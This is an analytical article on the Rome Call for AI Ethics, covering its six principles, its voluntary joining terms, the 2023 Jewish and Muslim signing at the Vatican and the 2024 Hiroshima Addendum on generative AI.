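# How the Rome Call for AI Ethics grew after 2020: religious, corporate and university signatories

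## What is the Rome Call, and what does a signature commit an organisation to?

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a statement of principles for the design and use of artificial intelligence. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies the ethics of medicine and human life, wrote it and signed it in Rome on 28 February 2020, along with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and an Italian government minister. Since then, universities, more technology companies and leaders of many religions have joined. The Call is voluntary and is not a treaty, a law or a technical standard. It is a few pages long and has an introduction, three parts on ethics, education and rights, and a closing list of six principles.

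### The first signatories

Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president, signed as sponsor of the initiative. The other four were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, director-general of FAO; and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister for innovation. It is not quite clear whom Pisano signed for. *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), the organisers' web copy of the launch-day press release, lists the Italian Government, but *The call*, their description of the document, lists the Ministry of Innovation.

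Paglia said at the launch that the Academy wanted to build a movement that would draw in public institutions, NGOs and industry, and to give them a common ethical language. He called the first signing a starting point and, according to the Rome Call release, told companies that joining had consequences for their costs and for how they develop and distribute products. Including such different bodies makes practical sense because companies build the systems, governments write the rules and run most of the schools, and the text's demands apply to all of them. A year later, in an anniversary release that FAO published, the Academy called for a "new alliance between research, science and ethics".

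Fortune (2020) noted on launch day that Facebook, Google and Amazon were missing from the first list of signatories, although all three belonged, like Microsoft and IBM, to the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group with its own ethical principles. Some critics had accused that group of using its influence to weaken government regulation, so a second set of principles backed by two of the same companies was bound to meet some suspicion.

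### Ethics, education and rights

The ethics part of the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. People are equal in dignity, and algorithms must not discriminate against them on grounds such as race, sex, religion or birth. Technical progress counts as true progress only if it includes every human being, aims at the good of humankind and of each person, and cares for the planet. The last requirement extends to the use of AI in sustainable food systems, which is FAO's field. This part also says that people must be aware when they are interacting with a machine. That is the easiest rule in the document to check, but oddly it is not repeated among the six principles.

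The Rome Call next covers education, and little of this part concerns how AI is made. The Rome Call seeks new curricula that join the humanities to science and technology, lifelong learning for older people (with offline services during the digital transition), and AI tools that help people with disabilities study and work. An education ministry or a university could act on most of this, and a chip company could fund some of it.

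The rights part deals with law. The signatories describe ethical commitment as a starting point and hold that values, principles and "in some cases, legal regulations" are indispensable. They want new regulation for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition. They also raise a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn an algorithm's purpose as well as the logic behind its decisions. However, the Pontifical Academy for Life text makes it essential only to *consider* such a duty, not to accept one.

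### The six principles

The examples in the right-hand column illustrate what the principles would require of a bank's system for screening loan applications. They are not part of the Call.

| Principle | Wording in the 2020 text | What it would ask of a loan-screening system |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "in principle, AI systems must be explainable" | The bank can tell a refused applicant which facts weighed against the application. |
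| Inclusion | "the needs of all human beings must be taken into consideration", with benefits and good conditions for each person as the aim | People with no credit history, or no smartphone, still have a workable way to apply. |
| Responsibility | Designers and deployers "must proceed with responsibility and transparency" | A named manager answers for wrong refusals and cannot blame the software. |
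| Impartiality | "do not create or act according to bias" | The bank checks whether postcode or surname is standing in for ethnic origin. |
| Reliability | "AI systems must be able to work reliably" | The same application gets the same answer on Monday and Friday, and accuracy holds up when the economy turns. |
| Security and privacy | "AI systems must work securely and respect the privacy of users" | The bank protects applicants' financial records and collects no more than the decision needs. |

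Hardly anyone would object to the Call's six principles, which is part of the difficulty with them. The Council of Europe (2020) reviewed 116 documents on AI ethics and found growing agreement on transparency, justice, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy, but sharp disagreement over what to do in practice. Most of the six principles fall within that common ground. The Call's emphasis on human dignity and the planet is more distinctive.

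The Call's principle of impartiality can be read in more than one way. Suppose that 80 of every 100 loan applicants from one district would repay, and 60 of every 100 from another. A system that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. Either policy could fairly be called impartial, and the Call has no rule for choosing between them, so two signatories could adopt opposite policies and both sincerely report that they had kept the principle.

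The wording has also shifted. On the Rome Call website the organisers use a shorter version of the six principles, in which "Responsibility" has become "Accountability" and means that someone must always answer for what a machine does. Transparency now means that AI systems "must be understandable to all". That is a far higher bar than explainable "in principle". A bank's model with several hundred inputs may be explainable to an auditor with a week to spare, yet few applicants would understand it. A company that signed the 2020 text could reasonably point to the easier version. (In July 2024 the Hiroshima Addendum applied the same six principles to generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video.)

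### Algorethics

The Call's word for its programme is "algorethics", a blend of "algorithm" and "ethics" that the 2020 text spells with a hyphen. The Pontifical Academy for Life uses it in two slightly different senses in that text. It first describes an "algor-ethical" vision as "ethics by design", present from the start of an algorithm's development. A few lines later, it describes algor-ethics as the ethical use of AI, as defined by the six principles.

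The first meaning is more demanding. For the loan system, it would mean settling ethical questions before there is a product to inspect. These include whether the system should predict repayment or the profit a customer will bring, whether the past decisions in the training data carry the prejudices of earlier loan officers, and who can overrule a refusal. A company that starts asking after launch can add a complaints desk, but by then it has already chosen what the system predicts and what data it learns from.

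The organisers still emphasise design. When the software company Salesforce signed in October 2025, the Holy See Press Office quoted Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro, by then the Academy's president, on the ability of such a company to build ethics into the "DNA" of AI from the design stage. This emphasis also helps to explain why the Academy courts large technology companies, which design AI systems. Yet the 2020 text does not include companies among the groups that should reach a consensus on the principles to build in, although two companies signed it. It lists politicians, UN and other intergovernmental agencies, researchers, universities and NGOs.

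### The conditions for joining

The 2020 text contains no terms of membership. They are on the *Join Us* page of the Rome Call's website, which begins with the kind of organisation the organisers are looking for. It should have the size, credibility and impact to speed up progress on AI ethics in a strategic sector such as technology, food safety, health or education, and be able to lead international debate on the Call's principles. It should also have shown over time, through concrete actions, that it wants to invest in AI ethics, and should not have adopted policies or taken actions incompatible with the principles.

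That last condition is the only one that could keep out a large and willing applicant, but its effect depends on who applies it and how. The organisers do not say who examines an applicant's record or how far back past conduct counts, and they give no example of an incompatible act. A big technology company with products in dozens of countries would struggle to meet the condition if it were read strictly, but could easily meet it under a loose reading.

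Organisations that join must then do four things:

- **Make concrete commitments to apply the principles.** This is the centre of the bargain. The signatory chooses the commitments, however, and there is no minimum. A bank might promise to test every lending model for bias before launch; it might equally promise a staff training day.
- **Promote the principles in their own fields.** This includes bringing in partners as possible new signatories, so each member becomes a recruiter.
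- **Report the initiatives they undertake.** The reporting should follow the principles of transparency and accountability, but the organisers specify no recipient, format or date. The duty also covers *initiatives*, which are what an organisation is usually glad to talk about. Nothing obliges a signatory to report a failure or a complaint. (Whether signatories have in fact reported is a separate matter, taken up later.)
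- **Give visibility to the Call.** A press release or a conference panel would do.

Two of the four, promotion and visibility, spread the Call without changing the signatory's own AI systems. In return, an organisation gets formal membership, a place in a network of like-minded organisations and a mention on the website. Each side therefore publicises the other, and this publicity is the easiest part of the exchange for either side to verify.

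### What anyone can enforce

The Rome Call's documents differ in how binding they make a signature sound. In the 2020 text, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics. On the website, the organisers write that signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. The joining conditions go further and include concrete commitments and reports.

None of these versions includes a way to enforce the commitments. Neither the 2020 text nor the joining page provides for an audit, a deadline or a procedure for removing a signatory that breaks its word. There is also no complaints channel for, say, a loan applicant who believes that a signatory's system discriminated against them. The organisers have published their own Mission Reports. An older copy of the Rome Call site offered one for 2023, and a later copy has one for 2024. These reports are a useful record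 of the initiative's activities, but they are no substitute for an outside check on its members because the people who promote the initiative produce them.

On the Call's first day, Fortune predicted that it might face the usual criticism of AI ethics charters, that they are vague, impractical and short of enforcement. That criticism has lasted. But a text with penalties would probably have attracted fewer companies and perhaps no UN agency, and the Academy wanted a broad range of signatories. The document itself also asks for regulation, which suggests that the signatories did not mean it to replace law. A public promise has some force even without legal enforcement, because employees, customers and journalists can quote it back to the organisation that made it. But that kind of pressure depends on specific promises and regular reports, and the joining conditions leave both to the signatory.

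Individual endorsers are a separate category from signatories. The menu on the Rome Call's *Press release* web page lists "Organisations" separately from "Endorsers", who are private people. The *Endorsers* table gives their nationality, employer and role, and includes a physician, a law professor and the director of Georgetown University's Kennedy Institute of Ethics. Each entry records one person's support and does not commit their employer to anything. One endorser is listed as a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, but this does not make that body a supporter or signatory of the Call. Counting the institutions in the table as members would therefore inflate the total.

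### Who runs the Call, and where it stands under Leo XIV

Pope Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation, a non-profit within the Academy, in April 2021 to spread the Call. There is little independent information about the foundation. An anonymous web page, vaticancityai.pages.dev's *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, lists Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who writes on the ethics of technology, as the foundation's scientific director, but that is weak evidence for who holds the post today. Pegoraro succeeded Paglia as president of the Academy in 2025. Recruitment continued after the change, and Salesforce signed that October.

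The larger change came on 25 May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, made AI a subject of formal papal teaching. An encyclical is a teaching letter of high authority within the Catholic Church, and this one calls for strong legal frameworks and for independent oversight of AI, which the Rome Call lacks. The encyclical does not declare that it replaces the Call, although The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* says it "formally supersedes" it. That claim is doubtful, because the Call is a joint text backed by Microsoft, IBM, FAO and many others, and a pope's letter does not cancel their signatures. Organisations also do not sign encyclicals, as they do the Call. But the Call now has less relative weight within the Vatican's own work, because the encyclical has much greater authority.

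Leo also approved an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which joins several dicasteries, the Vatican's equivalent of ministries. Spadaro's essay *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which shares the encyclical's title, treats the commission and the encyclical as parts of one institutional response. The Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026), which established the commission, gives three reasons for it, none of which is the Rome Call: the rapid spread of AI, its possible effects on humanity and the Church's concern for human dignity.

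*Pope Leo XIV creates new AI commission* (Esparza, 2026) describes the commission's job as coordinating the Church's response to AI. The commission first met on 17 June 2026. *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, 2026) lists seven member bodies: four dicasteries and the Pontifical Academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences. The Academy for Life, which wrote the Call, therefore holds one of the seven seats, and the coordinating role rotates among the members.

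## Why did Jewish and Muslim leaders sign in January 2023, and whom did they represent?

On 10 January 2023 a rabbi from Israel and a sheikh from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed the Rome Call at the Vatican, next to Archbishop Paglia, who had already signed it in 2020. The Jewish and Muslim speakers that day welcomed AI in principle but wanted moral limits on it, basing their reasons on their own scriptures and law. Both signatories came from institutions with close ties to their governments, and neither institution can speak for everyone of its faith.

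### The day at the Vatican

The RenAIssance Foundation, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's Commission for Interfaith Relations organised the signing, which they called Abrahamic because Judaism, Christianity and Islam all trace their origins to Abraham. The signing was the Foundation's first major event and came about six weeks after the release of ChatGPT, which had made AI a popular subject.

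The RenAIssance Foundation's official release, *AI Ethics* (2023), sets out the programme. The religious leaders spoke first. Paolo Benanti, the Foundation's scientific director, then gave a keynote on algorethics. He argued that algorithms work on numbers, so people need a language to translate moral values into something a machine can compute. The signing followed, and then an audience with Pope Francis. In the afternoon, academics and a former Spanish foreign minister discussed the ethics of technology, and the day closed with the reading of a Joint Declaration.

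Microsoft, IBM and FAO had already signed the Call and came to renew their commitment. Darío Gil, IBM's research director, told the meeting that AI ethics had no "grand solution" and that the same kind of software can find tumours or be used for harmful facial recognition. Brad Smith of Microsoft called the technology "too important to be left to the technologists alone". In the organisers' account, none of the three announced a new rule for its own systems.

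Paglia traced Microsoft's interest to a conversation in 2019. He said Smith told him that the company had excellent engineers and scientists but needed an ethical vision, or its technology would have no soul (Mstrofini, 2023).

### Which sheikh signed

Published accounts differ on who signed for the Muslim side. In its advance notice, the Holy See Press Office named Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, a prominent scholar of Islamic law who heads the Forum and chairs the UAE's Fatwa Council. Pope Francis greeted him by name in the *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (2023). *Abrahamic religions in favor of human-centered technology* (Tridente, 2023) also lists him among those the pope received, but the photograph with the article shows Francis greeting Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, Abdallah's son and the Forum's secretary general.

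Al Mahfoudh signed the Call. Abdallah sent a video message, and the official release describes Al Mahfoudh as attending on his behalf. Two press accounts, Catholic News Service's *North Star* (2023) and the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica's *Metaverso e intelligenza artificiale*, name Al Mahfoudh as the signatory. So does the RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), which says he was "representing" his father. The reports that name Abdallah instead probably relied on the advance notice.

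The difference matters because Abdallah holds two offices. The Forum is an association of scholars, and the Fatwa Council is a state body that issues official religious rulings. The Foundation gives both titles but does not say in which capacity Al Mahfoudh represented him. The Forum is more likely, since it helped organise the event and its secretary general signed.

Paglia signed as well, so there were three signatures but only two new signatories. Francis gave the Call his support without signing it.

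### Religious reasons and human rights

The 2020 text takes its idea of human dignity from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the religious leaders mostly reached similar conclusions from other starting points, but some of their arguments go beyond the Call's six principles.

Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz (also spelled Weiss) argued that human inventiveness comes from God's creation of people in the divine image. He held that Jews should therefore bless it, AI included, but that it needs moral guidance from God. Without that guidance, he saw a danger to human uniqueness and even to humanity's existence. He told the meeting that "intelligence doesn't make the human being" and that dignity comes from a "divine spark" within. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights mentions equal dignity and then reason and conscience, without explaining how they are related. If dignity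 depended on reason, machines that reasoned better than people would call human dignity into question. Weisz's argument avoids that problem, but only for those who share his belief.

He then turned to the golem of Jewish folklore, a giant clay figure that a mystical text brings to life. In one version, its maker creates it to defend a community and it runs amok. Weisz said that in every golem story, someone eventually has to destroy or dismantle it. According to Not In Heaven's *Do AI rabbis dream of electric herring*, a podcast page, he urged the Church to think of AI less as the Tower of Babel and more as the golem. The builders of Babel were wrong to attempt their tower at all, whereas the golem's maker had a good purpose but lost control. The golem therefore fits Weisz's position better, since he accepts the risks of invention if there are adequate safeguards. It also suggests that someone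 must be able to shut the system down, which none of the Call's six principles requires.

Abdallah bin Bayyah began with the Quranic prayer "My Lord, increase me in knowledge", which he took to cover worldly as well as religious learning. Catholic News Service reported that he wanted to protect researchers from interference as long as their work does no harm, and to restrain the pursuit of wealth in the name of progress where it harms others. His wording echoes a maxim of Islamic law that there should be neither harm nor the returning of harm. The maxim places a duty on whoever acts, rather than giving a right to a person who can claim it. If a company's recommendation system slowly made public debate more hostile, it might be hard to find one user whose rights the company had violated, but under the maxim the company would still be accountable for the harm.

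The Catholic speakers stayed closer to the language of rights. Francis called human rights "an important point of convergence" between different worldviews, but his main theme was fraternity, which he described as the precondition for technology that serves justice and peace. He drew this theme from his 2020 encyclical, *Fratelli Tutti*, and told the Jewish and Muslim delegations that its words had inspired their perspective too. But in the published extracts from their speeches, Weisz and bin Bayyah relied on Jewish and Islamic sources.

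Francis was most specific about asylum seekers, saying it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm. This is stricter than the Call, because he would object to letting a system decide asylum claims even if it were explainable, unbiased and reliable, with a named official answerable for its mistakes. In a Vatican News interview that Periódico Avenida (2023) reprinted, Paglia also warned that a government was preparing a tool to determine refugee status automatically, which would remove the conversation with the applicant. He feared more generally that people would become instruments of technology, and he suggested an international agreement on new technologies like the Paris Agreement on climate.

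The example was realistic. Tridente noted that migration offices in some European countries, including Germany, already used algorithms and that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had criticised the practice. According to the RenAIssance Foundation, its study centre followed up in April 2023 by producing a paper on AI in migration management and starting work on another.

### What the Joint Declaration added

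The Joint Declaration is separate from the Rome Call and did not amend it. In their release, the organisers attribute it to "the representatives of the three Abrahamic religions". On their RenAIssance Foundation page about the event, they make the much narrower and more accurate claim that it came from the representatives of "the three promoting organizations".

According to Catholic News Service, the declaration has two priorities: "Do no harm", especially to the most vulnerable, and "Leave no one behind", which means equal access to the benefits of technology. The declaration also states that voluntary regulation is "insufficient for the pace and scale of technological progress" and calls for international rules that encourage openness and adherence to clear ethical standards.

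On that account, signatories of the Call acquired no new duty. The 2020 text already ruled out using AI to exploit people, "especially those who are most vulnerable". *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) quoted that passage on the day of the launch. The Call's principle of inclusion, which requires considering everyone's needs, already covers most of "Leave no one behind", although equal access is a somewhat stronger demand. The sentences on regulation are for governments and international bodies to act on.

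The declaration takes a firmer view of law than the 2020 Call. In 2020 the signatories held that legal regulations were indispensable "in some cases". Three years later, at a signing ceremony for a voluntary document, the religious leaders endorsed the view that voluntary measures are not enough. But the companies reaffirmed the 2020 Call, and the organisers do not list them among the declaration's issuers. A technology company could therefore remain a signatory to the Call without accepting the declaration's stronger position.

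The religious leaders also noted in the declaration that about 80% of the world's people identify with a religious faith, which they cited as evidence of how much religious leaders can contribute to good government. The figure measures only affiliation, so it doesn't show how many of those people accept these particular leaders or agree with them about AI.

### Whom the Chief Rabbinate can speak for

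The Chief Rabbinate is Israel's official religious authority for Jews. Its powers under Israeli law include registering Jewish marriages and supervising kosher certification. Two national chief rabbis head it, one from the Ashkenazi tradition of central and eastern Europe and one from the Sephardi tradition of Spain, North Africa and the Middle East. The organisers call Weisz "Chief Rabbi", but he was a member of the Rabbinate's council, not one of the two chief rabbis.

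The Rabbinate can therefore speak as an Israeli state institution and, with some authority, for the Orthodox Jews who accept its rulings. It does not have that authority in the Reform and Conservative movements, to which many American Jews belong. Many secular Israelis deal with it only because Israel has no civil marriage.

Judaism also has no equivalent of the pope. David Zvi Kalman, a fellow quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *14 mostly Jewish thoughts on the Pope's AI Encyclical* (2026), sees this as an advantage because a small, decentralised religion can try "lots of little experiments" in AI theology and policy. Jewish leaders' views can differ widely. Weisz thought human invention deserved a blessing, while Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of the large Hasidic group Satmar, declared in May 2026 that people who use AI are "descending directly into hell" (Tikvah,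 2026). The Rabbinate's signature also did not decide for other Orthodox institutions. The president of Yeshiva University in New York signed the Call in Hiroshima in 2024, according to Queens Jewish Link's *Multifaith alliance of global religious and technology leaders signals commitment*.

### Whom the Abu Dhabi Forum can speak for

Abdallah bin Bayyah founded the Forum in 2014 under the patronage of the UAE's foreign minister. Its stated aim is to address the crises facing Islam worldwide through Islamic theology and law. The organisers report that more than 1,000 Islamic scholars, academics and other thinkers attended the launch. That indicates a wide network, but attending a conference does not authorise its host to sign documents on one's behalf.

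The Forum still has visible links with the Emirati state. When its officials met the Academy's in June 2026, the state news agency described their cooperation as part of the "vision" of the UAE's president, in a report that Aletihad published as *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026). When the two bodies signed a memorandum in May 2023, Paglia praised the Emirati model of tolerance as an example to other nations, according to ANI's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Pontifical Academy for Life sign MoU* (2023). A Muslim who distrusts the UAE's government would have reason to hesitate before accepting the Forum as a representative.

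Sunni Islam, the larger of the religion's two main branches, has no central authority that could sign for all its followers. The Fatwa Council's rulings have official force only in the UAE, and older centres of learning such as Al-Azhar in Cairo have their own standing. Shia Muslims follow their own senior jurists. Three years later, a Shia organisation in the United States, the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya (I.M.A.M.), also joined. It gives its joining date as 20 January 2026, and it appeared on the RenAIssance Foundation's list of supporters on 29 January. In its statement, I.M.A.M. connects the Call's principles to religious duties, interpreting responsibility, for example, to mean that anyone with technological power must answer for it morally. Its signature widens Muslim support for the Call, but a single American association cannot commit Shia Muslims elsewhere.

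Christianity was also only partly represented. In the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), the organisers describe the 2023 signatories as leaders of Christianity, Islam and Judaism, but the only Christian among them was a Catholic archbishop, who had no authority to sign for Protestant or Orthodox churches.

### The value of signing together

The organisers argue that an inter-religious event is valuable for the impact of its message, and that dialogue between religions builds peace and strengthens relations between East and West. Paglia expected the signing to raise awareness of ethical approaches to AI in fields such as health and education. Rabbi David Rosen of the American Jewish Committee, who spoke at the event, told Rome Reports (*Muslim, Jewish, and Christian leaders come to Rome to discuss ethical use*, 2023) that it helped to "cement our friendships" and affirm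 shared values.

Decent evidence supports the diplomatic part of this case. Israel and the UAE had established relations only in 2020, yet in January 2023 an Israeli state body and an Emirati body with a government patron jointly ran an event at the Vatican. In July 2024, nine months into the war in Gaza, the same three partners helped to organise the Hiroshima meeting. Bin Bayyah also called for a global ethical framework for AI that would involve religious leaders, scientists and policymakers, at a Forum seminar in Dubai in October 2025, as Gulf Today's *UAE Council for Fatwa chairman seeks global ethical framework for artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. It is much harder to show that the joint signature influenced anyone who builds AI.

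Rosen questioned the premise that religions should guide technology. In a speech he called potentially "heretical", he reminded the meeting that religion has its own history of abuse and argued that technology could help hold it to account, according to Jewish News' *Senior rabbi tells Vatican*. He wanted a partnership in which each side could challenge the other. A Times article excerpted by TORCH, Oxford University's humanities centre, makes the broader criticism that Vatican warnings have so far had no effect on American technology leaders. That criticism is about the Vatican's warnings in general, but it has some relevance to this event because the organisers placed so much weight on its message.

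Weisz may have developed doubts as well. In May 2026 he published a blog essay in The Times of Israel called *The Illusion of Algor-Ethics*, a surprising title from someone who had signed a call for algorethics. Still, he opens it with evident pride in having brought the golem to the Vatican.

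## What did the Hiroshima meeting of July 2024 add?

On 9 and 10 July 2024, leaders of Buddhist, Shinto, Sikh and other religious bodies met in Hiroshima and signed the Rome Call. Until then, its religious signatories had come mainly from Christianity, Judaism and Islam. The meeting also produced the Hiroshima Addendum, which applies the Call's six principles to generative AI, and the Hiroshima Appeal, a separate statement about war, nuclear weapons and AI in weapons. The new signatures widened the Call's religious base, but less than the organisers claimed when they said it represented most people on Earth.

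### Why the organisers chose Hiroshima

The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate organised the meeting with a new partner, Religions for Peace Japan, a branch of an international interfaith network. The Holy See Press Office counted eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories, thirteen nations and more than 150 participants. The first day was a conference on the science, uses and regulation of AI. The programme for the second day began with testimony from an atomic bomb survivor and a visit to the cenotaph for the victims, followed by the signing in the Peace Memorial Park.

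The organisers chose Hiroshima because they believed no other city was as strong a reminder of the consequences of destructive technology. The mayor, Kazumi Matsui (2024), also expected the location to bring the results wider coverage.

Brad Smith of Microsoft used the Hiroshima setting to compare AI with atomic power. He argued that people used the atom as a weapon before they made it a tool, whereas AI began as a tool and needs regulation to keep it from becoming a weapon, according to Ichikawa (2024), in *Religious Leaders, Academic Experts, and Tech Leaders Discuss AI Ethics for Peace*. The participants who adopted the Hiroshima Appeal took a darker view, saying that AI was already in use in many of the world's wars.

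### Who signed

The organisers' releases give totals but do not name the sixteen. AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024) names some of them: the president of the World Fellowship of Buddhists, leaders of Shinto sects and the secretary general of the Bahá'í International Community. Bhai Sahib Bhai Mohinder Singh, who chairs the Sikh organisation Guru Nanak Nishkam Sewak Jatha, said at the ceremony that the Call provides a "much-needed global moral check".

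A later press release from Religions for Peace Japan (WCRP日本委員会), *岸田首相と面会し、「平和のためのＡＩ倫理」国際会合の実施を報告* (2024), counts sixteen individual signers from thirteen organisations, made up of eleven religions and two universities. The Vatican's first-day description of "16 religious leaders" was therefore a little loose. The number of distinct religions may also be lower than eleven, because the release counts religions as organisations. If two Shinto bodies signed, for example, they may have counted as two of the eleven.

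The Vatican and its Japanese partner issued nearly identical releases on 10 July but named different religions:

| Religion | Vatican release | Japanese partner's release |
|---|---|---|
| Buddhism, Hinduism, Bahá'í | Yes | Yes |
| Zoroastrianism | Yes | No |
| Shinto, Confucianism, Sikhism | No | Yes |

The two lists do not contradict each other, because both begin with "such as" and end with "many other". Together they include seven religions, or ten with Christianity, Judaism and Islam, which is one short of eleven. It is odd that the Vatican left out Shinto at a signing in Japan, and several press reports that followed its list left it out too. AFP's report supports the Japanese partner on Shinto and Sikhism. Neither release names the bodies that signed for Hinduism, Zoroastrianism or Confucianism. Confucianism is a particularly hard case because many scholars class it as a philosophy.

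### Jewish and Muslim delegates during the Gaza war

Bringing Jewish and Muslim representatives to the same table during the war in Gaza was "no easy feat", according to Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024). Andrea Ciucci, a priest who helped coordinate the event and is secretary general of the RenAIssance Foundation, joked to the news service that religions that sit down to discuss theology "will never get out of it alive", but said they can meet to do something for the good of humanity.

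AI suited that approach well because neither delegation had to concede anything about its faith or the war to discuss it. The opening speeches, as quoted by the Holy See Press Office, kept to AI. Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah wanted AI systems to be morally sound as well as technically advanced. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, who had warned the Vatican audience about the golem in 2023, was much more positive about AI this time and said that it "strengthens our faith in God".

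The Hiroshima Appeal demands an immediate end to all armed conflicts, which plainly includes Gaza. But it names no war and blames no government, which probably made it easier for both delegations to accept. There is little reason to think the meeting affected the fighting. The cooperation between institutions did last, at least on one side. The Rome Call website reports that the Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum signed a memorandum on AI ethics in November 2026.

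### How the Addendum changes the six principles

Paolo Benanti presented Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* on the first day. It is about a page long and takes the Rome Call's principles in order, using "Accountability" where the 2020 text has "Responsibility".

| Principle | Main demand in 2020 | Main demand for generative AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Systems are explainable in principle | Every user can recognise machine-made output at once |
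| Inclusion | Everyone's needs count, and everyone can benefit | Tools respect different cultures, traditions and languages |
| Accountability | Designers and deployers act responsibly | Standards certify where digital content came from, and people can trace its history |
| Impartiality | Systems neither create bias nor act on it | Generated content does not perpetuate or amplify existing biases |
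| Reliability | Systems can work reliably | Reliability and robustness receive "special attention" |
| Security and privacy | Systems are secure and respect users' privacy | The same, given the "great power" of these systems |

The Addendum changes transparency the most. In 2020, transparency meant that someone should be able to explain how the system works. The Addendum applies the requirement to the output instead. This makes sense for generative AI, because a person looking at a photograph mainly wants to know whether the event happened, and explaining how the model works would do little to answer that. The new wording also adds to the principles something close to the rule that people must be aware when they are interacting with a machine, which the 2020 signatories had left in the ethics part.

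The standard "immediately recognizable to each user" is demanding because it applies to text as well as pictures, and a paragraph that someone copies from a chatbot into an email carries no label. The Addendum also does not distinguish an article written entirely by AI from one whose author used AI to correct the grammar.

The Addendum makes the accountability principle more specific but also narrower. The 2020 text made designers and deployers responsible for their conduct in general, and a loan applicant could invoke that against a bank. The Addendum focuses on misinformation and calls for a reliable way to trace images, video and audio, but it does not name who should write the standards or pay for them. At least one signatory was already working on this. Microsoft helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity in 2021, and that industry group already publishes a technical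 standard of this kind.

The Addendum usefully emphasizes language in the inclusion principle. A chatbot that gives sound medical information in English but poor information in Khmer would not meet this principle, even if the service were free. But the Addendum does not repeat the 2020 aim that everyone should benefit, so anyone arguing for wider access would still have to cite the older text.

The Addendum applies impartiality to content rather than decisions, which creates a new difficulty. Suppose that 80% of the nurses in a country are women, and a user asks an image generator for 100 pictures of nurses there. If 95 of the pictures show women, the generator has amplified an existing imbalance. If 80 do, it has portrayed the profession accurately, but a critic could argue that it perpetuates a stereotype. If 50 do, it has avoided the stereotype but misrepresented the country. The Addendum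 rules out the first result but gives no guidance on choosing between the other two.

The last two principles change little. "Special attention" to reliability is, if anything, weaker than the 2020 requirement that systems be able to work reliably, although robustness (holding up under unusual or hostile inputs) is a sensible addition. The privacy principle still protects only users, which leaves out people who appear in a fabricated video but never used the software, and people whose personal data was used to train a model.

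Outside the six principles, the Addendum extends responsibility to suppliers and users of generative AI, whereas the 2020 principle covered only those who design and deploy AI. It also asks for attention to generative AI's long-term effects on society and the environment. It does not mention payment or consent for the writers and artists whose work trained the models, which was one of the main disputes over generative AI when Benanti presented the Addendum.

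### A fabricated election video

Smith told the Hiroshima meeting that people had already used AI to mislead voters. If, two days before an election, someone used a video generator to fake a clip of a candidate admitting to taking a bribe, the generator's maker could meet much of the 2020 text even as the clip spread. Its engineers might be able to explain the system, which could work reliably and leak no user's data. The responsibility principle would apply, but only as a general duty to act responsibly.

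The Addendum gives the candidate much more to cite. The company should have made the clip recognisable as machine-made, perhaps with a visible label and a hidden watermark. It should also support a provenance record, a digital history that stays with the file. In a typical design, the camera or software attaches a cryptographic signature when it creates the file, and editing programs add entries for later changes. If someone alters the file without adding an entry, the signature no longer matches. The person who made the clip now has a responsibility too, as a user of generative AI.

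But these measures work best on people who are not trying to deceive anyone. The maker of the clip can film it off a screen, so that the copy lacks the record, or use a model whose developer adds no watermark. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 clips about the election, 950 are genuine and 50 are generated. Labels remain on 40 of the generated clips, and 190 of the genuine ones carry a camera's record. That leaves 770 unmarked clips, of which 10 are fake. A voter who distrusted every unmarked clip would reject 760 genuine ones to avoid those 10.

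Provenance records would become more useful if most cameras and phones made them, because a clip without one would then be unusual. That depends on device makers, social media platforms and news organisations, many of which have not signed the Call. For now, if the forger altered a real speech, the candidate's best defence may be a signed recording of the original.

### Does the Addendum bind earlier signatories?

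Before the meeting, the Holy See Press Office announced that the Addendum "will become an integral part" of the Call. The Japanese notice, WCRP日本委員会's *平和のための AI倫理* (2024), has a weaker phrase meaning "an important part". An integral part would presumably apply to everyone who has signed the Call, while a merely important one might be only guidance.

The organisers' accounts of the event favour the weaker reading. The organisers report that Benanti presented the Addendum and that the religious leaders signed the Call, but they do not report that earlier signatories voted on, signed or formally accepted the Addendum. The 2020 text contains no procedure for amending the Call. IBM reaffirmed its commitment in Hiroshima, but its account of the meeting mentions neither the Addendum nor the Appeal.

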